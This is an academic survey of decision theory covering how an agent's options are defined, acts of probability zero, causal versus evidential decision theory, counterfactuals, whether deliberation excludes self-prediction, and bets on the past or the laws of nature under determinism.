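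A decision that the agent wrongly believes she can make therefore keeps the consequences she expects, though she is required to do only the part she can. If she is wrongly certain that she can't make a decision, the table omits it. Critics object that people are rarely certain of their abilities. Mullen replies that doubts affecting every option equally don't prevent an agent from ranking her options, as when she might have a heart attack in the next few seconds.

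Brenda's doubts affect only the creek. Leaving the creek out of her table would give the right answer only by accident, because going home would still rank highest if she wanted to continue the hike badly enough to justify the risk. Mullen therefore adds a counterfactual to her options, "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This can be true whether or not the demon is there. If its truth gives her no information about the demon, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, and she should go home. If continuing the hike were worth 100, it would score 25 and she should choose it.

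A counterfactual is an odd thing to choose, because it isn't something Brenda does. Mullen accepts this and concludes that options need not resemble actions. They are propositions, and an agent takes an option by making it true.

### Options as bodily movements

Koon keeps the requirement of ability and concludes that options depend on the outside world. On this view, an option specifies what the agent does, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty she consciously controls. The hiker's options include many slightly different ways of running up and pushing off, but "leap across" is too coarse to be one of them. The person at the safe can press the keys in a million different sequences. One of these is the right code, but she assesses it by her own beliefs, so it scores −0.99 like the others.

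A mistake about what a movement will achieve affects only its score, but a mistake about whether you can make the movement affects which acts are in the table. Suppose that in Pollock's finger example your right finger is still paralysed but you are certain that it has recovered. Wiggling it is not an option and has no consequence, so you ought to wiggle the left one for $10. If you did that on a whim, while believing that you were giving up $100, you would escape criticism. Koon admits that this is unsatisfactory.

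If ability alone determined your options, wiggling the right finger would be an option worth $100 once it had recovered, even if you were certain that it hadn't. But it would be unfair to criticise you for not wiggling it. Koon therefore distinguishes two senses of "ought". The table leaves the movement out when "ought" is relative to your beliefs, but includes it when "ought" is relative to your evidence and you should have realised that the finger works.

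These conditions do not help when the agent is reasonably unsure whether they can perform an act. In a variant of the finger example, the prizes are $95 for wiggling the left finger and $100 for wiggling the right. The right finger has recovered, but your evidence makes this only 90% likely. You justifiably believe that you can wiggle it, so the decision table includes a row for wiggling it, worth $100. But trying to wiggle it has an expected value of only $90, so you would do better to use the left finger. The ravine case has the same problem, with higher stakes.

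Koon mentions a similar case, in which someone who can walk a tightrope across a canyon sensibly declines because she is not certain that she can. According to Koon, Hedden dropped the requirement that agents believe they can take their options because he found no way for decision theory to handle uncertainty about what the options are. Koon argues that no theory can make people infallible about their options, since any ability might fail in the next second. Koon also argues that we know our simple movements at least as well as our decisions. That may make mistakes rarer, but decision theory still needs a way to score a movement that might fail.

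### Schwarz's "virtual" options

Schwarz thinks that options correspond to decisions, but that agents often can't describe those decisions precisely enough. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so chooses among thousands of positions of his joints. The description "decide to hit the target" does not distinguish between these choices, and the marksman would not recognise a description that did so by listing exact joint angles. He would therefore not be irrational to miss a prize offered for choosing a particular set of angles.

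Jeffrey suggested treating options as gambles. The hiker would choose a gamble with a 0.6 probability of crossing and a 0.4 probability of falling, which gives the right score of −20. But this does not explain where the probabilities come from, or how they should change if she learns that the far edge is icy.

Schwarz bases his explanation on the design of robots. Suppose a robot can send its motors a command that normally moves it left, and its probability function contains a label for that command. Given the label, the robot assigns a probability of 80% to moving left and 20% to staying put. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it can change both figures to 50%. Schwarz proposes that a model of human choice should likewise have a label, which he calls a "virtual" option proposition, for each internal state that can start an action. These labels do not describe the action or anything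 else, so choosing one can make an agent certain of it without making her certain that she will succeed.

The hiker has a label for the decision that would start her leap. If she makes that decision, she has a 0.6 chance of crossing and a 0.4 chance of falling, so the label scores −20. The person at the safe has a label for each code she could enter, and each scores −0.99. If the hiker is wrongly certain that she will clear the ravine, her label scores 100, and if she is wrongly certain that she will fall, it scores −200. Either way, the label stays in the table, and she can correct its probabilities by practising on a narrower gap.

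This proposal handles the safe and the ravine better than the others, but demons are still a problem. If a demon would strike you down as soon as you were about to decide to turn left, you can't choose the label for turning left, although it is still in your table. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He admits that the case is more worrying if you merely suspect that the demon is there. If you decide to turn left, the demon has not stopped you, so the probability of being struck down given that decision is zero, and the danger gives you no reason to avoid making it. Brenda is in this position. Schwarz's restriction leaves her without advice, while Mullen's counterfactual at least implies that she should go home.

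Schwarz allows ordinary descriptions of acts, rather than meaningless labels, in everyday decision tables. "Eat a berry from this bush" will do if failure is unlikely and allowing for it would not change the choice. When failure matters, the row should describe an attempt or a decision. The hiker can write "try to leap" and include both reaching the far side and falling among the consequences, and the person at the safe can write "enter a code" and include setting off the alarm.

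## Acts the agent is certain not to perform

Jeffrey's theory assigns no value to an act that the agent is certain not to perform, even if she could easily perform it. A cook who is certain she will break an egg into a saucer therefore cannot use the theory to value breaking it into the bowl or throwing it away.

### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) describes a related problem with the act that the agent is certain to perform. The act gets the same value as a proposition that is bound to be true, so it seems to gain her nothing. Jeffrey replied that she can compare how things looked before and after she made up her mind, and count herself better off if they have improved. Joyce objects that the cook should also be able to judge that the bowl is better than throwing the egg away, and that Jeffrey's reply does not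 allow this. People often justify a choice by ranking the options they turned down, and they mean the ranking as a current opinion, not a memory of an earlier one.

Assigning each alternative a tiny probability would give it a value, but a misleading one, as with the agent that takes its best act only if cosmic rays strike it. Such a mistake can also be self-perpetuating. Suppose a walker can go home by a footbridge or by a longer road. Getting home by the bridge is worth 10, falling off it is worth −100 and taking the road is worth 6. She crosses the bridge when she is drunk but never when she is sober. Tonight she feels sober, but she assigns a probability of 0.001 to being drunk without noticing. The probability of falling off the bridge is 0.9 for someone drunk and 0.01 for someone sober.

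Given that she crosses, she must be drunk, so crossing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89 by Jeffrey's formula, and she takes the road. Yet she is almost certainly sober, and crossing sober is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, which is more than taking the road is worth. Because she never crosses sober, crossing remains a sign of drunkenness, and she will take the road again tomorrow for the same reason.

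Joyce recommends a different repair for Jeffrey's theory, which is to take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi and the philosopher Karl Popper developed functions of this kind. They keep the rule that

P(*a* and *c*) = P(*a*) · P(*c* given *a*).

When P(*a*) is zero, both sides of this rule are zero whatever the last term is, so the rule still allows the agent to give that term a definite value. A cook who is certain not to throw the egg away can still assign a probability of 0.9 to the egg being good if thrown away, and value throwing it away at 7.55, as in Savage's theory.

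This does not help the walker, because even if she becomes certain that she will take the road, she can still treat crossing as a sign of drunkenness and set the probability of falling, given that she crosses, at 0.9. Joyce warns that these functions measure how welcome the news of an act would be, which may differ from how much good the act would do.

### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The walker needs to know what would happen if she crossed. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built this question into the calculation of expected utility:

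U(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *c*) · u(*c*),

where the sum runs over the possible consequences *c*, and "*a* □→ *c*" abbreviates the counterfactual "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". The formula never divides by P(*a*), so it does not matter if P(*a*) is zero. The walker's probability that she would fall if she crossed is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.011. Crossing is therefore worth about 8.8, and she should take the bridge.

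Theories of this type are causal decision theories, while theories like Jeffrey's, which evaluate an act by what it indicates, are evidential decision theories. The two types can disagree when an act and an outcome have a common cause. If a gene caused both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself were harmless, smoking would be evidence of a higher risk of cancer, but abstaining would not lower that risk.

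Joyce argues that the two theories agree about what is valuable and differ only over how to suppose that an act is performed. An evidential theorist supposes this as if learning that the act was performed, and a causal theorist asks what would be the case if it were. Either kind of supposition must make the act certain and give every proposition at least the prior probability of its conjunction with the act. Joyce proves a representation theorem for preferences under suppositions that covers both theories and needs no constant acts.

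Gibbard and Harper's formula requires an account of when a counterfactual is true. The best-known accounts, by Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), use possible worlds. Roughly, "if *a* were the case, *c* would be the case" is true if, of all the worlds where *a* holds, the one most like the actual world is one where *c* also holds. The probability of the counterfactual is then the total probability of the worlds for which the most similar world where *a* holds is also one where *c* holds.

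If the walker is in fact sober, then in the nearest world where she crosses, she presumably crosses sober, because an evening of heavy drinking would be a bigger change. But someone who gave more weight to preserving her habits would say that if she had crossed, she would have been drunk. Crossing would then be worth −89 again. The formula helps her only if she measures similarity in a way that holds fixed what happened that evening before she chose.

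It would be convenient to avoid these judgments by equating the probability of "if *a*, then *c*" with the conditional probability of *c* given *a*. In 1976 Lewis proved that no conditional can satisfy this equation in general. Suppose that it holds and continues to hold whatever the agent learns. If she learned *c*, the conditional would have a probability of 1, and if she learned that *c* was false, it would have a probability of 0. Its probability now must be the average of these, which is

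1 × P(*c*) + 0 × P(not *c*) = P(*c*).

So the probability of *c* given *a* would always equal the probability of *c*, and no act could be evidence for anything. For the walker, the probability of falling given that she crosses, which is 0.9, would have to equal her overall probability of falling, which is 0.0009.

Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that the other known proposals fail too, so nobody has a coherent way to assign probabilities to counterfactuals about acts. That seems too strong, because the nearest-world method gives probabilities that obey all the usual rules if there is always exactly one nearest world. It is harder to justify that assumption or a particular measure of similarity.

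### Whether an unperformed act has definite consequences

Suppose an agent declines to toss a fair coin that would have paid 10 on heads and 4 on tails, so that the toss was worth 7. The worlds in which the coin lands heads seem no more like the actual world than those in which it lands tails. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true only if its second part holds in all the nearest worlds where its first part does, so "if tossed, it would have landed heads" and "if tossed, it would have landed tails" are both false. If the agent is sure of this, she gives both probability zero, and Gibbard and Harper's formula values the toss at 0. Stalnaker held that there is always a single nearest world, but that it can be indeterminate which one it is. Then it is true that the coin would have landed one way or the other, and the agent can divide her confidence equally between the two.

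Gibbard later made this assumption explicit when he used Savage's theorem to support causal decision theory. Joyce reports that, on this approach, the agent must be certain which of the things she cares about would accompany each act in each state, and that her act would make no difference to the state. The states must therefore specify how each coin would land if someone tossed it, much as Schipper's canonical states specify what every action would yield. Joyce adds that the approach also retains Savage's constant acts.

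Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory works without definite outcomes. The agent considers hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on what she does, and these hypotheses may include chances. "If I tossed the coin, heads would have a chance of one half" can be true even when nothing settles how the coin would land, and it is enough to give the toss its value of 7. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this view too ecumenical. The coin example suggests that the choice of formulation can matter.

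Indefinite outcomes cause more trouble in ethics, where many philosophers hold that an act is right if it has the best consequences. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. On a literal reading, going to the pub has no consequences, since it never happened. Only helping her has any, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst.

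The usual remedy is to call an act right if it would have the best consequences when performed. Hájek doubts that there are facts about what those consequences would be. If the world involves chance, nothing determines how a coin would have landed after the visit to the pub, or which sperm would have reached which egg. A slight delay can change which child is conceived, which then affects that child's descendants and everyone they meet, so the indeterminacy spreads through the rest of history.

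The problem would remain in a deterministic world, because "you go to the pub" doesn't specify exactly how you go. Arriving one millisecond later might lead to a terrible future instead of a wonderful one. A more exact description would narrow the possibilities, but nobody can choose to arrive at a particular millisecond, so the act it describes is no longer an option. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness. Even an exact description of the visit would leave open what the rest of the world was doing at the time, which also affects the future.

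Hájek thinks that detailed claims about what would have followed from an act are false, whereas followers of Stalnaker would call them indeterminate. On either view the claims are not true, so there is usually no fact about which of two acts would have had the better consequences. The theory therefore gives no answer even in obvious cases, such as whether donating to charity is better than going on a killing spree.

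Some philosophers respond that for every supposition, there is a basic fact about which complete world would have been actual, though nobody could know it. Hájek answers that the toss eventually settles a prediction about a coin, but nothing similar could settle a claim about a coin that nobody ever tosses. Considering only short-term consequences does not help either. Suppose a psychopath could connect a doomsday device that goes off if a fair coin lands heads. Connecting it is plainly wrong, yet it is not true that billions of people would die if he did, since the coin might land tails.

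Hájek prefers to say that the right act is the one with the highest expected value, calculated from the chance of each consequence given the act. The chance that connecting the device would kill billions is one half, whether or not anyone connects it, and this is enough to make connecting it wrong. Chances are much less sensitive than outcomes to small differences in timing. This proposal treats conditional chances as more basic than the chances of acts, as Rényi and Popper's functions do with degrees of belief. But it also avoids the walker's mistake, because if she is sober when she chooses, her chance of falling if she crosses is 0.01, whatever her habits.

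### Bonanno's "either not this act or this outcome"

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that an agent who is still deciding does not need to compare possible worlds for similarity. He reads "if I do *a*, the outcome will be *x*" as a material conditional, which means only "either I don't do *a*, or the outcome will be *x*". The standard objection is that a material conditional is true whenever the agent does not do *a*. If the walker takes the road, "if I cross, I will fall" and "if I cross, I will grow wings" are both true. Before she chooses, her probability for each is at least 0.999, because that is the probability that she doesn't cross, and putting such numbers into Gibbard and Harper's formula would give meaningless results.

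An example from Allan Gibbard, which Bonanno simplifies, illustrates the objection. Pete and Gus each draw one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep his winnings, or he can play, in which case he doubles them if his card is higher than Gus's and loses them if it is lower. Pete has drawn the 1 and Gus has drawn the 2. Zack sees only Gus's card and is sure that Pete would not play a card he knew was lower, so he believes that if Pete plays, he will win. Jack sees both cards and believes that if Pete plays, he will lose. If Pete quits, both material conditionals are true, but Pete would have lost his winnings if he had relied on Zack's and played.

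Bonanno replies that a choice depends on which conditionals the agent believes, not on which are true, and that a deliberating agent must regard every available act as one he might perform. Pete knows he has the lowest card, so he loses in every possibility he considers in which he plays. He therefore believes Jack's conditional but not Zack's.

Another example shows what happens once the agent has decided. Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right-hand tap is marked "c", which he takes to mean "cold", although it stands for *caldo*, the Italian for "hot". Before choosing, he considers two possibilities: he turns the left tap and gets hot water, or he turns the right tap and gets cold. "If I turn the right tap, I will get hot water" is trivially true in the first possibility, where he does not turn the right tap, but false in the second, so he does not believe it.

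Once Bob decides on the left tap, he rules out turning the right one, so he trivially believes every material conditional about turning it. Bonanno accepts that the material conditional no longer works at this stage. Bob can still say "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water", but Bonanno treats this as a statement about Bob's earlier beliefs rather than the plumbing. It is true if Bob believed the corresponding material conditional before he chose, even though the right tap would in fact have given him hot water.

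This answers the objection for agents who began with an open mind, but it gives no value to an act that the agent was certain from the start not to perform, because there is no earlier belief to restate. When Bonanno adds probabilities, he also requires the agent's beliefs about her circumstances to be the same whichever act she supposes. The walker must then assign a probability of 0.001 to being drunk whether she supposes that she crosses or that she takes the road, and crossing is worth 8.8, as it was for Gibbard and Harper. But to get this answer she must set aside her well-founded belief that she crosses only when drunk.

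### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Bonanno's requirement that every option stay open is part of a longer debate about whether people can predict a choice while they are making it. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that they cannot, a view he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong form of this thesis. In the weak form, a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. In the strong form, which Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no probabilities at all.

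If the strong thesis is correct, a deliberating agent never has to condition on an act of probability zero. Jeffrey's theory in its original form would have to be given up, because it assigns probabilities to acts. Rabinowicz thinks this would be a limited loss, since the agent could have a probability for each consequence given each act without having one for the act itself. However, she could not also have probabilities for acts given consequences, because the two sets of probabilities together usually determine how probable the act is. Suppose the probability of a consequence is 0.8 given an act and 0.2 otherwise, and the probability of the act is 0.8 given the consequence and 0.2 otherwise. The act must then have a probability of 0.5.

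Spohn's argument for the strong thesis, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, starts from the idea that probabilities guide betting. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 should pay up to 70% of the prize for a bet on it. This fails for bets on one's own acts. Suppose an act is worth 4 less than the best alternative. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent performs the act is worth taking, because the net gain of 5 makes the act the best one. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 is not worth taking, because a net gain of 2 is too small to do so. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so there is no single rate at which the agent is willing to bet on the act, and hence no probability. Rabinowicz objects that the argument works only if the agent is sure that, once she has taken the bet, she will perform whichever act is best. If she can work out which act that is, she can predict her choice,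 and even the weak thesis rules that out.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, relies on the view that an act the agent is certain she will not perform is not one of her options, even if she thinks she has the power to perform it. He distinguishes certainty from a probability of one. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach a half with probability one, but it is still possible that it won't. An act could therefore have a probability of zero and still be an option, as long as the agent had not ruled it out.

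Levi's argument applies to the cook, for whom the saucer is worth 9.3 and the next best option, the bowl, is worth 9.0. Suppose someone offers the cook a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if the cook uses the saucer. The cook can take the bet and use the saucer, so the cook gains by buying the bet at any price below 1 and breaks even at exactly 1. If betting prices measure probabilities, the cook must be certain to use the saucer. Using the bowl and throwing the egg away are then not options, so the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out. The same would be true of every choice by a rational agent. To avoid this, Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing among.

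Rabinowicz replies that the argument shows only that the cook would accept the bet in combination with using the saucer. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate but not to accelerate alone, and a cook who had any doubt about using the saucer would not pay the full price for a bet on it. Levi answers that the cook controls both parts of the combination, which leaves no room for doubt, and that anyone who does doubt is predicting, not deliberating. But the bet gives the cook a reason to use the saucer, so it is a poor test of what the cook believed beforehand. Levi says that his argument depends on treating betting prices as probabilities and that an agent could coherently have probabilities that did not guide betting, though he regards such probabilities as useless for deliberation.

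Levi's view of feasibility also has an awkward result. Suppose a smoker is certain that she will light the next cigarette, although she could easily refrain. Refraining is then not one of her options, so she need not consider it and decision theory can't recommend it, even if it is by far the best thing she could do.

According to Elliott, probabilities for acts could exist without being useful. In Savage's theory, the desirability of an event that the agent can't influence plays no part in her choice, but people still prefer some such events to others. Elliott's example is a choice between drinks with and without caffeine. Someone who nearly always chooses caffeine can be confident, even while deciding, of doing so again, and may occasionally be surprised by ordering herbal tea.

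The strong thesis also conflicts, as Elliott points out, with conditionalisation, the usual rule for changing beliefs. Under this rule, when people learn something, their new probabilities should equal their old ones conditional on what they have learned. Levi allows people to have probabilities for their future choices, and everyone allows them for past ones, so the coffee drinker can be confident today about what she will order tomorrow, and confident afterwards about what she ordered. But according to the thesis, she has no probability for that order while she is placing it. Under conditionalisation, a probability cannot vanish and come back a moment later with a different value.

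In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts. Liu and Price defend the thesis against him as a special case of what philosophers call transparency, the way people know their own minds. Someone who asks herself whether she believes that it will rain usually considers the weather, not her own psychology. Similarly, someone who asks herself what she will do may simply consider what to do.

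Bonanno uses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan to give a separate reason for not treating one's own choices as evidence. In the example, Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them but would much rather live with them than die. He is sure that he is not a psychopath, so he plans to press the button. Then he learns of a study in which every psychopath, but few other people, was just as sure of not being one. If 1% of people are psychopaths and 1% of the rest are that sure, the probability that he is one rises to about one half, and he decides not to press. But in the same study, every psychopath pressed a fake button. His decision not to press is therefore evidence that he is not a psychopath, which is a reason to press.

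Bonanno concludes that a theory of deliberation should not let agents draw evidence from their beliefs or choices. The example shows that such evidence can make an agent keep reversing his decision, but Paul may still have a view about how likely he is to press the button. Rabinowicz describes a milder version of the thesis, on which people keep their predictions about themselves but cannot use them while they deliberate. Elliott finds something like this more plausible than the claim that the predictions do not exist. On that version, the walker can be certain she will take the road and still work out that crossing the bridge would be better, provided she bases the calculation on what would happen if she crossed and not on what her crossing would reveal about her.

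## Acts excluded by the laws of nature or by logic

The walker who takes the long road home could have crossed the footbridge instead. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If determinism is true, the past and the laws fix that she takes the road, so for her to have crossed the bridge, one or the other would have had to be different. The same is true of every option that anyone turns down. To say what such an option would have led to, we have to decide whether to suppose a different past or different laws.

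In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow describes a conflict between two claims. The first is that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated. The second is that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both sound true, but under determinism the standard theories of counterfactuals must deny one of them. The conflict rarely affects a decision, because a stray neuron firing in the cook's brain, or a slightly different arrangement of atoms long ago, would not change the condition of the egg. It matters when the payoffs depend on the past or the laws of nature.

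### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets of this kind as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must either raise or lower her hand, and each commits her to a bet on the same proposition, D. D is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now lower her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she does not yet know which movement she will make.

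| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | +$1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the distant past, so causal decision theory uses the same probability of D for both movements. If that probability is *p*, raising her hand is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and lowering it is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Raising it is better by 9, whatever *p* is.

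But two of the four results cannot occur. If Suzie raises her hand, D is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, D is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, and a bookmaker who kept offering her the bet could take a dollar from her each time she followed causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, she should lower her hand, because each movement counts as evidence about D.

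The table resembles Newcomb's problem, the case philosophers most often use to argue for causal decision theory. You can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. A causal decision theorist who thinks Suzie should lower her hand needs a reason that does not also count against taking both boxes.

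Schwarz does not share Ahmed's judgment about Suzie. He objects that people often take the bet to be about whether the past *causes* her to lower her hand. That hypothesis implies that she lowers it, so it may be within her control. Ahmed's exact wording avoids this problem. D concerns only the state of the world on one day and what our laws imply about it, so D would still be true if a miracle then allowed her to raise her hand.

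### Breaking a law or changing the past

Causal decision theory tells Suzie to raise her hand only if D would be the same whichever movement she made. Lewis's account of counterfactuals implies that it would be. In the nearest world where she acts differently, history matches ours until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" breaks one of our laws. For example, a neuron fires that did not fire in our world.

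The advice is even stranger when the bet is on the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) discusses a version in which a scientist is writing the conclusion to a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. She must affirm or deny L, she cares only about being right, and she is almost certain that L is true. On Lewis's account, the main possibilities are as follows.

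| | L is true and she affirms it | L is true and she denies it | L is false whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she affirmed L | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| If she denied L | Right | Wrong | Right |

In the first column, the past and L determine that she affirms L. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and her denial right. In the second column, the past and L determine that she denies L. If she had affirmed it, L would have been false, so she would have been wrong either way.

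Denying L is the better answer in the third column and is never the worse one. The two answers do equally well in the few possibilities that the table leaves out. Causal decision theory therefore permits the scientist to deny a theory she is almost certain of. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that it requires her to do so if she gives the third column any probability above zero.

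The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr hold instead that if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different. This view gives the right advice in both bets. What the scientist writes does not affect whether L is true, so she should affirm it. If Suzie had raised her hand, the distant past would have led her to raise it, so D would have been false and she would have lost. Dorr argues that the change in the past is easy to accept because it could be confined to details such as the exact positions of atoms.

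Williamson and Sandgren reply that the payoffs could depend on those details. Suppose a researcher is certain of determinism and almost certain of H, the hypothesis that the universe was once in a particular state. If H is true and she affirms it, then on Dorr's view, if she had denied it, the past would have been different, H would have been false, and her denial would have been right. So she would do no worse by denying H, however strong her evidence for it.

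Suzie's problem also returns if her bet is reworded. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment replaces D with the claim that the laws, combined with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday at noon, determine that she does not raise her hand. A different movement might have required a different past, but it would not have changed which state was the actual one. Whether the claim is true therefore does not depend on what she does, and causal decision theory again tells her to raise her hand.

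| Bet | Better choice | Advice if counterfactuals keep the past and break a law | Advice if they keep the laws and change the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| On D, as Ahmed words it | Lower hand | Raise hand | Lower hand |
| On the laws | Affirm L | May deny L | Affirm L |
| On history | Affirm H | Affirm H | May deny H |

Some causal decision theorists accept that Suzie should raise her hand, for the same reason that they take both boxes. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that accepting this does not let them give the right advice about the laws. The proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it, including those of Jeffrey, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce.

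Elga imagines an agent who faces two decisions. In the first, she affirms L by raising her hand and denies L by keeping it down. In the second, she slightly prefers to keep her hand down, but badly wants a proposition about the past, R, to be true. R is the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. She cannot influence R, so the reasoning that favours taking both boxes also favours keeping her hand down.

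1. Supposing that she raises her hand, L can be true only if R is true. So L is at most as probable as R.
2. To recommend keeping her hand down however much she cares about R, a theory must make R at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it.
3. Supposing that she keeps her hand down, R can be true only if L is false. So R is at most as probable as the falsity of L.

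Therefore, L is no more likely to be true, supposing she raises her hand, than it is to be false, supposing she keeps it down. These two probabilities are her chances of being right in the first decision, so the theory cannot recommend affirming L there.

One response is to let the facts the agent holds fixed vary with the decision. McNamara develops a theory of this kind, in which counterfactuals hold fixed the answer to whatever question is important in the context. When the scientist is considering whether L is true, the nearest world where she writes something else is one where L has the same truth value as in ours. Elga thinks the approach is worth exploring but warns that it is hard to say in general what should be held fixed, especially in decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

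The choice also matters in ethics. *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (Gustafsson 2019) describes a selfish person who becomes a banker and does little good, although she would have done more as a volunteer. In the nearest world where she volunteers, she is more altruistic. In the banking world nearest to that one, she is still altruistic and gives her money away, which does the most good of all. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, she acts wrongly whichever she does.

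### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, agree with Ahmed about what Suzie should do but want to keep causal decision theory. They accept that if D is true, she would win $10 by raising her hand. They deny that this gives her any reason to raise it, because she knows that she could win the $10 only if a law failed. Their "selective" version of the theory has three steps:

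1. Cross out every combination of an act and a state that the agent knows would violate the laws.
2. For each act, remove the states crossed out for that act and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate expected utility in the usual way, and choose the act with the most.

Suzie crosses out two combinations: raising her hand when D is true, and lowering it when D is false. Raising it is then worth −1 and lowering it is worth 1, so she lowers it. Most people who believe in determinism have nothing to cross out, because they think all their options but one would violate a law but don't know which ones. The selective theory therefore agrees with causal decision theory in ordinary decisions. Sandgren and Williamson think it still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*,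 Solomon doubts that it can do so in every version of the problem.

Joyce defends causal decision theory differently, by denying that Suzie faces a real decision. If each state allows only one act, she can find out what she will do but has nothing to choose. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which such an agent plainly needs advice. There are two bets, A and B, and three possible pasts, each of which determines which bet the agent takes. The first past leads to bet B and a win of 100, the second to bet A and a loss of 100, and the third to bet A and a win of 200. Barbara is almost certain that the actual past is the second, and Ian is almost certain that it is the third. Barbara should take bet B and Ian bet A. Each of them can treat both bets as open, because neither knows which one the past determines.

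The selective theory does not help with the bet on the laws, because the scientist doesn't know which answer L would make her give and so has nothing to cross out. Williamson and Sandgren therefore add a second amendment to ensure that whether L is true would not depend on what she did. They offer two ways to do this.

One option Williamson and Sandgren consider is to allow impossible worlds, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. In the nearest world where the scientist gives the other answer, the past and the laws are the same as ours, although together they entail that she does not give it. Nolan argues that some impossible worlds are much more like ours than others. For example, a world where Thomas Hobbes squared the circle and kept it secret is more like ours than one where every statement is true. Williamson and Sandgren likewise count a world as less similar the more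 impossibilities it contains, so the nearest one contains little else that is impossible besides the scientist's different answer.

The other way uses only possible worlds and takes the bet to be about the laws of the *actual* world. If the scientist had denied L, a small miracle would have made L false in the world she was in, but her claim would still have been about our world, where L is true. Williamson and Sandgren argue that if the bet were instead about the laws of whichever world she ends up in, she would not face a coherent decision, because her choice would affect how her payoff depends on her choice.

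Both amendments are necessary. Holding the laws and the past fixed makes Suzie's bet a coherent decision, but without the selective rule, raising her hand would be the rational choice under the theory.

It is also unclear how sure an agent must be before crossing out a result. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that D's truth rules out her raising her hand and D's falsity rules out her lowering it. If crossing out requires certainty, she must consider all four results, and she should raise her hand after all. A lower threshold avoids this, but any exact figure looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge instead of a particular degree of confidence, but they do not settle the question.

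Kment's main objection is that the theory still gives the wrong advice when chance is also involved. Suppose that yesterday, out of Suzie's sight, someone tossed a coin with a 0.4 probability of heads. Raising her hand pays $1 if D is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it pays $1 if D is true and the coin landed tails. Suzie should lower her hand, because D is then true and she has a 0.6 chance of winning. If she raises it, D is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4.

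But she could win or lose with either movement without violating any law, so Kment argues that there is no outcome to exclude. If the probability of D is *p*, raising her hand is worth *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.6*p* + 0.4, and lowering it is worth only 0.6*p*. Sandgren and Williamson could get the right answer by treating "heads and D" and "heads and not D" as separate states and excluding the act of raising her hand in the first. But they define a state by what each act would lead to in it, and if the coin landed heads, each act would lead to the same result whether or not D is true. They would need a new reason to separate the two states.

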